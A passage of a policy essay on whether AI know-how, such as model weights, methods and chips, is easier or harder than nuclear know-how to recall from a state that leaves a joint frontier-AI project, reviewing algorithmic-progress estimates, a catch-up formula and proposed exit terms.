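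Anyone who copies the logs of AI agents' work takes more. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. The system then held mainly what employees had chosen to tell each other. A complete record of agents' work would be much more valuable to an attacker, and a partner's researchers might need to read it every day.

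A project can also use the logs to monitor its own staff. In November 2026 the hospitality company Dorsia sued a former engineer, alleging that he had used a Claude account it paid for to plan a move to a competitor. The complaint cites the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. A joint project could check what a departing member's staff had asked its model to find or summarise, but the logs would not show what they remembered from the answers.

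The weights also become more valuable as models learn to write training code and run experiments, because a copy then includes some of the skill needed to build the next model. If the project has trained the model on its own code and records, the copy may also contain some of the project's secrets. Trailing developers already rent part of this skill from the leaders. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its own software development.

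AI systems have not fully replaced researchers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work to test whether they could automate the institute. In October, the answer was "not yet". The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short articles, so the result is weak evidence about running a training cluster. But it suggests that some of an organisation's knowledge is still in its people, perhaps mostly their judgement about what is worth doing and whether the work is good enough.

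A member that lost access to the project's model would immediately lose part of its research capacity. It could replace some of that with an open-weight model, which in December 2026 would have been about three months behind the best public model on Raschka's measure. That gap may matter more over time. In April, Epoch AI thought that AI was speeding up the leaders' research noticeably but not dramatically. It expected the effect to grow within a few years and possibly widen their lead.

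Compute limits how much a departing member could do with what it took. A laboratory with many chips can run thousands of copies of its model on research at once, while a departing member with the same weights but few chips could run only a handful.

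## Whether AI know-how is easier or harder to recall than nuclear know-how

A state that left a joint AI project with a copy of the model would have the finished product, which none of the four nuclear states got from its partner. But the copy would go out of date quickly. Age hardly mattered for the bomb that William Penney's team exploded in 1952, which closely followed a design from 1945.

Five differences between nuclear and AI know-how affect what a partner can recall or withhold.

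| Point of comparison | Nuclear | AI | Easier to recall or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Papers copy easily, plants and skills do not | Weights, code and logs copy exactly | Nuclear |
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material, which a state can learn to make | Advanced chips, which very few companies can make | AI, for building new models |
| Obsolescence | Old designs still work | A leading model loses its lead within months | AI |
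| Visible success | Others can detect a test | Data centres are visible, but the models in them are not | Nuclear |
| Access without possession | Rare | Normal, over the internet | AI |

### Copies that nobody can count

AI know-how may be harder to recall than nuclear know-how partly because copies of a model are hard to account for. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Training produces many copies because developers spread the weights over many chips and save intermediate versions. If only a few parties had the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. Barnett is writing about models that could cause a catastrophe, which call for a very high standard of proof, and a joint project parting from an ally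 might accept a lower standard.

Nuclear documents were easy to copy too, but France and China needed years to build plants before they could use theirs. Someone with stolen AI model weights needs much less. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise argues that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once the weights or the know-how are released or leaked.

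The hardware is also easier to move in secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but chips give off none. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

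Short ideas are probably the hardest thing to recall. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse and the spread of hardware as only difficult. Other laboratories built reasoning models quickly, which fits Toby Ord's prediction that key ideas would leak. But nuclear ideas were hard to contain as well. Hatz cites a study that found the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success.

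How much a leaked idea is worth is a separate question. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to greater training compute. They found that some companies consistently got more out of the same compute, but this mattered mainly for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50.

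These figures suggest that a departing member's methods would help it more with building a cheap, middling model than a leading one. But the study does not show that chips alone are enough to build a leading model, because all the leading developers in the sample already knew how to manage large training runs. The data also end before most reasoning models came out.

A partner would also find it harder to detect a former member's use of shared AI know-how than of shared nuclear know-how. American intelligence identified the Lanzhou enrichment plant while China was still building it, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. Satellite images and building permits reveal large AI data centres, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks, but they do not show which model is running inside. Barnett writes that the tools for telling training apart from ordinary use are still prototypes. Nuclear work can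 also be hidden, though, as American inspectors visited Dimona and never found the plutonium plant.

### Chips, ageing models and hosted access

The case that AI know-how is easier to recall rests on withholding what a former partner needs next. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares controls on AI chips to the export controls that limit the spread of fissile material. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and so has a commercial reason to favour such controls. However, Mertens and colleagues, who work at a university, also conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

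A chip cutoff could last longer than the nuclear ones did. China produced its own weapon-grade uranium three years and five months after the Soviet specialists left Lanzhou. Almost all the computing power behind leading AI models still comes from one chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Even China, with a large electronics industry, has not caught up. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

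Chips already in the country would keep working after a cutoff, just as the diffusion machines at Lanzhou did. But old chips become less competitive every year, while plutonium from 1960 is still useful in a bomb. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year.

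Models become outdated even faster than chips. The lag between the best public models and open-weight models suggests that a copy of the best public model would stay ahead of free downloads for only two to ten months. After that, the partner that shared it would have little reason to want it back, unless the model was dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after better models appeared.

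Some ideas also last much longer than the models built on them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains in language models, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and leading developers still use it.

A partner's strongest control over AI is hosting, which lets a member use a model without holding the weights. The closest nuclear equivalent is an American bomb stored at an ally's air base under American guard. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 Anthropic barred users in restricted regions such as China and companies anywhere that owners from those regions control. Unlike the nuclear cutoffs, the shutdown of Fable 5 also stopped people from using something they already relied on.

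Fake accounts and saved answers make hosting less secure than this suggests. Hosting also suits customers better than partners, because partners would see far more than the model's answers and might not agree to depend on a computer in another country. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell objected to an American enrichment plant in 1941 because it would have made Britain dependent on another country.

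A finished model is therefore harder to recall than anything in the nuclear cases, but the means to build later models are easier to withhold. How far behind a departing member would fall depends partly on how fast methods improve.

### How fast the methods improve

Researchers usually measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same level of performance. If the figure is threefold, a model that took 30,000 chips to train last year takes 10,000 this year, over the same length of time. Published estimates range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year.

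Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives the lowest figure, which covers only improvements that remain when training data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year, but for the cost of running models, which it infers from prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

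Estimates that include better data are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50, and suggests that better data explain much of it. If so, a member that left with the project's algorithms but lost its supply of new training data would fall behind faster than its engineers might expect.

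The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, may be the most relevant to a departing member. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after someone has first reached it. This is the rate that matters to a follower, which knows what is possible and can learn from the leader's model. But the estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, and another way of combining the same kind of data gives 16-fold.

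The gains also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years (about 2.7-fold a year) with a gain of about 20-fold (1.35-fold a year) on very small training runs. A member that left with all the project's ideas but few of its chips would therefore benefit less from the ideas. The loss of benefit is probably much smaller than this gap, though, because no government would train models as small as those in the experiments.

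### An illustration of how far a leaver falls behind

Suppose a state leaves a joint project with a share *s* of the compute that the remaining members have. Its methods improve by a factor *h* each year and theirs by a factor *g*. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If both sides start with the same methods and their computing power grows at the same rate, the ratio between their effective compute after *t* years is:

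gap = (1/s) × (g/h)^t

With the made-up values s = 0.2, g = 3 and h = 2, the remaining members start with five times the leaver's effective compute. The ratio rises to 7.5 after one year and 11.25 after two.

We can convert the gap to months by finding how long ago the remaining members had as much effective compute as the leaver has now. Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) say that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the remaining members' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The lag in months is then 12 × ln(gap) / ln(15), which is about seven months when the state leaves, nine after one year and 11 after two. At tenfold growth a year, which *From AGI to ASI* calls conservative, the lag after two years would be nearly 13 months.

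Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change to the example | Gap after two years | Months behind after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| The leaver's methods improve as fast as the others' (h = 3) | 5 | 7 |
| The leaver's methods stop improving (h = 1) | 45 | 17 |
| The others' methods improve tenfold a year (g = 10) | 125 | 15 |
| The leaver has 3 percent as much compute (s = 0.03) | 75 | 19 |
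| The leaver's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, not fivefold | 45 | 17 |
| The leaver's compute does not grow at all | 281 | 25 |

The formula implicitly assumes that the leaver's compute keeps growing as fast as everyone else's, and after two years this is its most important assumption. Losing all access to new chips would set the leaver back 14 months, more than twice as much as losing all improvement in its methods. No growth at all is an extreme case, because the leaver could use its existing chips for longer or put more of them into a single training run, but slower growth is quite likely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. At its present rate, frontier training compute grows by the same factor in about a year and a half. More efficient chips would close only part of the difference.

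The starting share matters almost as much, and for most states it would be small. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that China had 15 percent of the world's computing power in AI clusters. The United States had about three-quarters, which left about 10 percent for everyone else. A country with 2 percent of the total would have roughly 3 percent as much computing power as the United States.

The long dispute over the rate of algorithmic progress matters less than whether the leaver's methods keep pace with the others'. If both sides' methods improve 1.6-fold a year, a leaver with a fifth of the compute is about nine months behind. If both improve 60-fold a year, the leaver is only about three months behind, because each month of progress is worth more compute.

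We can also replace the made-up inputs with published ones. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about 0.14. We can assume that the remaining members' methods improve 2.5-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's figure, and that the leaver's improve 1.6-fold, which is Gundlach's. With these inputs, the leaver is nine months behind when it leaves and nearly 14 months behind two years later. Nobody has measured the rate for a state that has left a joint project, so Gundlach's figure is only a substitute, and it assumes that the leaver cannot improve its data.

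China provides a rough check on the formula. If Chinese and American methods both improved sixfold a year, the formula would put China seven months behind, which matches the average lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The predicted lag would be nine months if methods improved 2.5-fold a year, and six months if they improved tenfold. The match is partly luck, since companies rather than countries train models, and China also learns from American ones. Still, it suggests that a state can keep its methods close to the leaders' for years without belonging to their project.

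### What a few months are worth

The nuclear cutoffs probably delayed each state by zero to three years. China's bomb changed its position in the world in 1964 much as it would have in 1962. A lead of months could matter more in AI if someone could use the time to do lasting damage or to get further ahead.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the model Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A country without an equally good model would have been slower to find the flaws in its own software. Anthropic thinks democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone else. The company sells what it says governments need, but its point about cybersecurity does not depend on that, since attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws.

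OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks short periods matter, but for a reason that favors slowing down. After a security breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, he said companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even if a cutoff delayed a rival by only a few months, defenders could use that time to repair software.

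The bigger worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a large one. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared this to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers only if AI systems take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and the amount of research each chip can do also rises quickly enough.

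Tadepalli finds that the first condition probably holds and that the second is borderline. On the central estimates, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute researchers need to run experiments and train new models. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress says that shortages of compute will probably prevent runaway acceleration, but does not rule it out.

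If research did accelerate this way, the remaining members would benefit most because they have more chips to run AI researchers on. The leaver could lose several months of progress in the first month, and the illustration's steady growth rates would no longer apply.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. On this view, a state that got a better model seven months early would spend most of that time working out how to use it. Data centres are also slow to build, with a gigawatt-scale one taking about two years.

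Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion about small delays by different reasoning. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This argument applies to delays of days or weeks, not to a lag of a year.

The record since 2023 partly supports both sides. Chinese models have trailed American ones the whole time, and the United States has not gained a decisive military or political advantage from it. But Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A company that lags by months may lose most of the market, because customers can switch to the best model at once. The Chinese companies also have fewer chips and poorer access to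 foreign customers, so the lag explains only part of the difference in earnings.

A decisive period could be short. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how much warning the leading members of an agreement to limit AI would need to stay ahead of an outside state that gets enough chips to match them. Finke's answer is four months, which is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far.

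How much a delay matters also depends on what a departing state wants AI for. A government that wanted to use AI in its hospitals and tax offices would lose little by being ten months behind, because reorganising the work would probably take longer than that. If it wanted AI to defend against cyberattacks, the same delay could do serious harm, because attackers with a newer model could find flaws that its own model had missed.

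## What plans for joint AI projects say about a member leaving

In early December 2026 no joint project between states to build frontier AI was operating, so no state had left one. The closest to such a project was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven states, including France, Germany and Italy, launched with the European Commission on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says work will start in the second quarter of 2027. Plans for large European computing centres are at an earlier stage. The EU opened its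 call for seven AI "gigafactories" only in July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

We have to look at proposals for exit terms, and these cover how states would join much more fully than how they would leave.

### What the proposals provide

Several proposals borrow the name of CERN, the physics laboratory that European states built together because none could afford its machines alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European version that would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. Its full members would be EU states, their close neighbours and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get only cloud services and non-sensitive research.

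The institution would publish the weights of its safer models and license those of riskier ones to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely. A member that left would in practice keep any weights its firms had received. It would also keep what its researchers had learned, which Petropoulos and colleagues count as a benefit. They want scientists and engineers to bring techniques back to their home institutions.

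Their membership rules would let the other members punish misconduct, such as passing technology on without permission, by suspending a state's voting rights, restricting its access to sensitive technology and finally expelling it. The rules do not cover a state that chooses to leave, or what an expelled member would have to return.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. The US government would consult its partners but make the decisions itself, and the partners "could always withdraw participation". Belfield treats this option mainly as a check on the US government, which would have to keep most partners content. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Allies would use the models remotely or, if security were good enough,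 receive the weights through licensed companies or agencies.

Belfield compares the licensed bodies to power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant while inspectors watch for diversion. The comparison works less well when an ally leaves, because a power station uses up its fuel, while a company could run the same weights indefinitely. Belfield does not explain who would make the company delete them. An ally that had only used the models remotely would be closer to Britain in 1946, which had its scientists' memories but no access to the plants.

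In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes pooling the most valuable knowledge last. Countries and companies would cooperate first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and only then combine their computing power and secret methods to build more capable models. A state that left early would therefore learn little about building such models.

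Brundage also suggests dividing the project's algorithmic secrets among its staff to limit the "blast radius" of any leaker or defector, but worries that too much division would make the project hard for outsiders to trust. Brundage asks how members could wind the project down gracefully if it failed, but does not answer the question.

Forethought published a draft treaty with its proposal in January 2026. The project would own the models and all other intellectual property. If the technology allows, it would encrypt the weights and give a piece to each of the nine founding members. Six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Every founder's leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also leave a smaller member with no model it could run on its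 own.

The draft has no withdrawal clause. If four founders left with their pieces of the key, the other five could no longer decrypt the stored weights, and a departed founder might still be able to switch off the data centres. The members could issue new pieces and change the switches before the founders left, but they would need to have agreed to this in advance.

Forethought's rules for outsiders suggest how a member that left would be treated. Outside states that do not train frontier models would be "in good standing" and get cheap remote access and a share of the profits, while those that do train them would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy the most advanced chips.

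Members of a treaty without an exit clause can leave only under certain conditions. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave such a treaty if all parties consent, if they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also justify leaving, but only if the original circumstances were essential to the parties' consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks this could happen if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A member that wanted to leave could argue for months about whether it was allowed to, while its staff went on learning.

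Finke's own proposal of July 2026 has the clearest terms for leaving, but it concerns an agreement to limit the compute used in training, not a joint project. The agreement would last five years and could be extended by two. A state could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. An earlier study of 86 international agreements found that most required more than four months' notice. Finke does not discuss know-how, since members would not pool their research.

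| Proposal | Who would hold the know-how | What a leaver would probably keep | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Central teams, partner institutions and licensed firms | Techniques, and any weights its firms had received | Suspension and expulsion |
| Belfield | Clusters in the United States, and licensed bodies in allied states | Its staff's knowledge, and perhaps licensed weights | Allies may withdraw, on unstated terms |
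| Brundage | Groups of staff who each know a part | Security and safety work, and later some methods | None |
| Forethought | The project and the companies it hires | Its staff's knowledge and one unusable piece of the weights | None |
| Finke | Each state separately | Everything it had | Four months' notice |

### Before sharing

The nuclear cases suggest that a member should judge each item it shares as if the item could never be taken back. Britain sent Washington the Maud report in 1941 before the two governments had agreed on any terms, and a year later it had little left to bargain with.

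In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) suggests that the British and American AI safety institutes sort information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The institutes could share evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. They would keep model weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets out of the wider network, though they might share some sensitive information with a trusted ally.

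Thurnherr is concerned with leaks to outsiders, but a joint project would have to ask the same questions about its own members, because any of them might leave. It should treat any weights it licenses to a member as given away, but it can end a member's remote access.

Britain's wartime work on electromagnetic enrichment is a case against withholding knowledge that can't be recalled. The British kept what they had learned, but their bomb programme never used it. If General Groves had refused to share it because he could not take it back, he would have lost the help of 35 people and gained very little. The knowledge a departing member keeps matters only if that member can use it, which in AI depends largely on the chips it has.

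The nuclear record also suggests a problem with Brundage's proposal to divide secrets among individuals. Each Soviet lecturer in China explained only his own part of the bomb, but the Chinese could put the parts together. The British veterans of Los Alamos likewise pooled their memories in a joint manual. Closing a whole field to a country worked better. The Americans kept the British mission out of plutonium metallurgy, and Harwell had to work it out for itself. An AI project could also close a field to a member, but that member would notice and might object to helping fund the project.

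Safety research can help a competitor because, as Thurnherr points out, making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable. That makes it awkward to share first, though it seems the obvious choice. American reactor specialists visiting Britain in 1948 corrected a design fault in the Windscale piles, which were meant to make plutonium for bombs. Without their advice, Britain would probably still have built the piles, but with the fault.

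### At a rupture

Cutting off a partner may make it more determined and end the influence of the side that shared its know-how. China named its first bomb after the month Moscow refused to send the model, and Moscow lost its remaining leverage when it withdrew its specialists a year later. A cutoff can also stop that side from seeing how the work is going. France stopped supervising Israel's plutonium plant while a French company was still building it.

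The name of the Chinese bomb is weaker evidence of resolve than it seems, because China's leaders had approved a weapons programme more than four years before the refusal. In other cases, a cutoff or the threat of one won concessions. Britain accepted American terms in 1943 because it could not spare the labour and steel for its own plants. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant in 1976 when Washington put their alliance at risk. Both countries needed something only the United States could provide.

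The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 may have added urgency to European plans for a joint AI project. About six months later, the seven states launched EFAI, which Telecompaper describes as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. But the idea predates the shutdown, since Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a CERN for AI before Petropoulos and colleagues published their plan in 2025.

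A project can also respond in steps. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When the Soviet Union cut off part of its aid to China in June 1959, it left its specialists there for another year, but the partial cutoff also warned the managers at Lanzhou to hurry before the rest of the aid stopped.

A four-month notice period in an AI project would also give a departing member's staff time to copy every file they could open. The agreement could therefore end a member's access to weights and secret methods on the day it gives notice, and end its membership later. This would be hard on a state that might still change its mind. North Korea gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice ran out, though Finke adds that it withdrew in 2003.

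Staff also need to know what they may use after they return home. Jules Guéron and Lew Kowarski got contradictory instructions when they left Montreal. Petropoulos and colleagues welcome the spread of techniques to members' home institutions, but the remaining members might not welcome it when the home institutions are in a state they have just expelled. They could offer that state's researchers jobs with the project, as the Allies did when they kept Hans Halban in North America for a year, but this would only postpone the problem unless the researchers stayed.

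### Readmission

Britain regained American cooperation in 1958 partly because of what it had achieved alone. A state that left an AI project might conclude that it should build a frontier model as fast as possible and then ask to rejoin. Under Forethought's rules, however, an outsider would stay in good standing only by not training such models.

Negotiators would have to choose between rewarding independent achievement and rewarding restraint. Rewarding achievement encourages the race that a joint project is supposed to prevent. If they reward restraint instead, a state has less to offer the longer it stays outside, so it would need some assurance that the others would still take it back.

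In the nuclear cases, building a bomb was not enough to restore a former partner's help, nor was it always necessary. China had both atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1967, but the Soviet Union did not resume its help. Britain got some American information in 1948, before it had a bomb, because the United States needed uranium ore.

Some members of an AI project would have something as valuable as uranium ore was to nuclear projects. Brundage points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine that makers of advanced chips need. The Netherlands could therefore expect better terms than a state with only researchers to offer. Belfield thinks allies with such resources might threaten to build a rival project, but calls this very much second best because several of them depend on American protection.

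States have also rejoined agreements without having to prove anything. Finke notes that the United States left the Paris climate agreement, soon returned and then decided to leave again. Its return gave it no access to secrets, so the other members risked little. In an AI project, a returning state could learn the latest methods and leave again. The members could let it return in stages, starting with remote access and safety research.

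### Whether these lessons ask too much

If members assume they can't get back what they share, they may share too little for the project to be worth having. Caution led Britain to turn down an American offer of a joint nuclear project in 1941, and within a year it could join only as a junior partner. Lord Cherwell had objected to depending on the Americans rather than to losing secrets, but caution over secrets could have the same result. Belfield expects allies and companies to refuse to invest without clear terms of access.

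Brundage suggests building trust in small steps. One company might commit 1 percent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also sign contracts that bind them only once enough others have joined. These steps suit compute better than knowledge, because a member can take back its computing time but not ideas it has already shared.

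The objection is weaker for AI methods that soon go out of date than for models that stay dangerous. Chatham House warns that outside researchers may need to copy a model to design good tests for it. A project that never let copies out might therefore learn less about its most dangerous models, unless it brought the researchers to its computers.

Another objection is that a cutoff can be worthwhile even if the leaver eventually catches up. Forethought argues that being able to pause development for just a few months "could be hugely valuable" when AI is advancing very fast. On this view, setting a former member back a year would be a success.

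The value of that time depends on how the remaining members use it. Enforcing the cutoff may be justified if they use the time to test their models and repair software, but using it only to get further ahead gives the leaver more reason to cut corners without making anyone safer.

Enforcement also deprives them of information. Belfield expects members of a joint project to tell one another when a large training run will start, how long it will last and how much compute it will use. A state that the others had cut off would have little reason to keep sharing this. By contrast, the limited exchange of 1948 let American engineers see for themselves that Britain had a plutonium programme.
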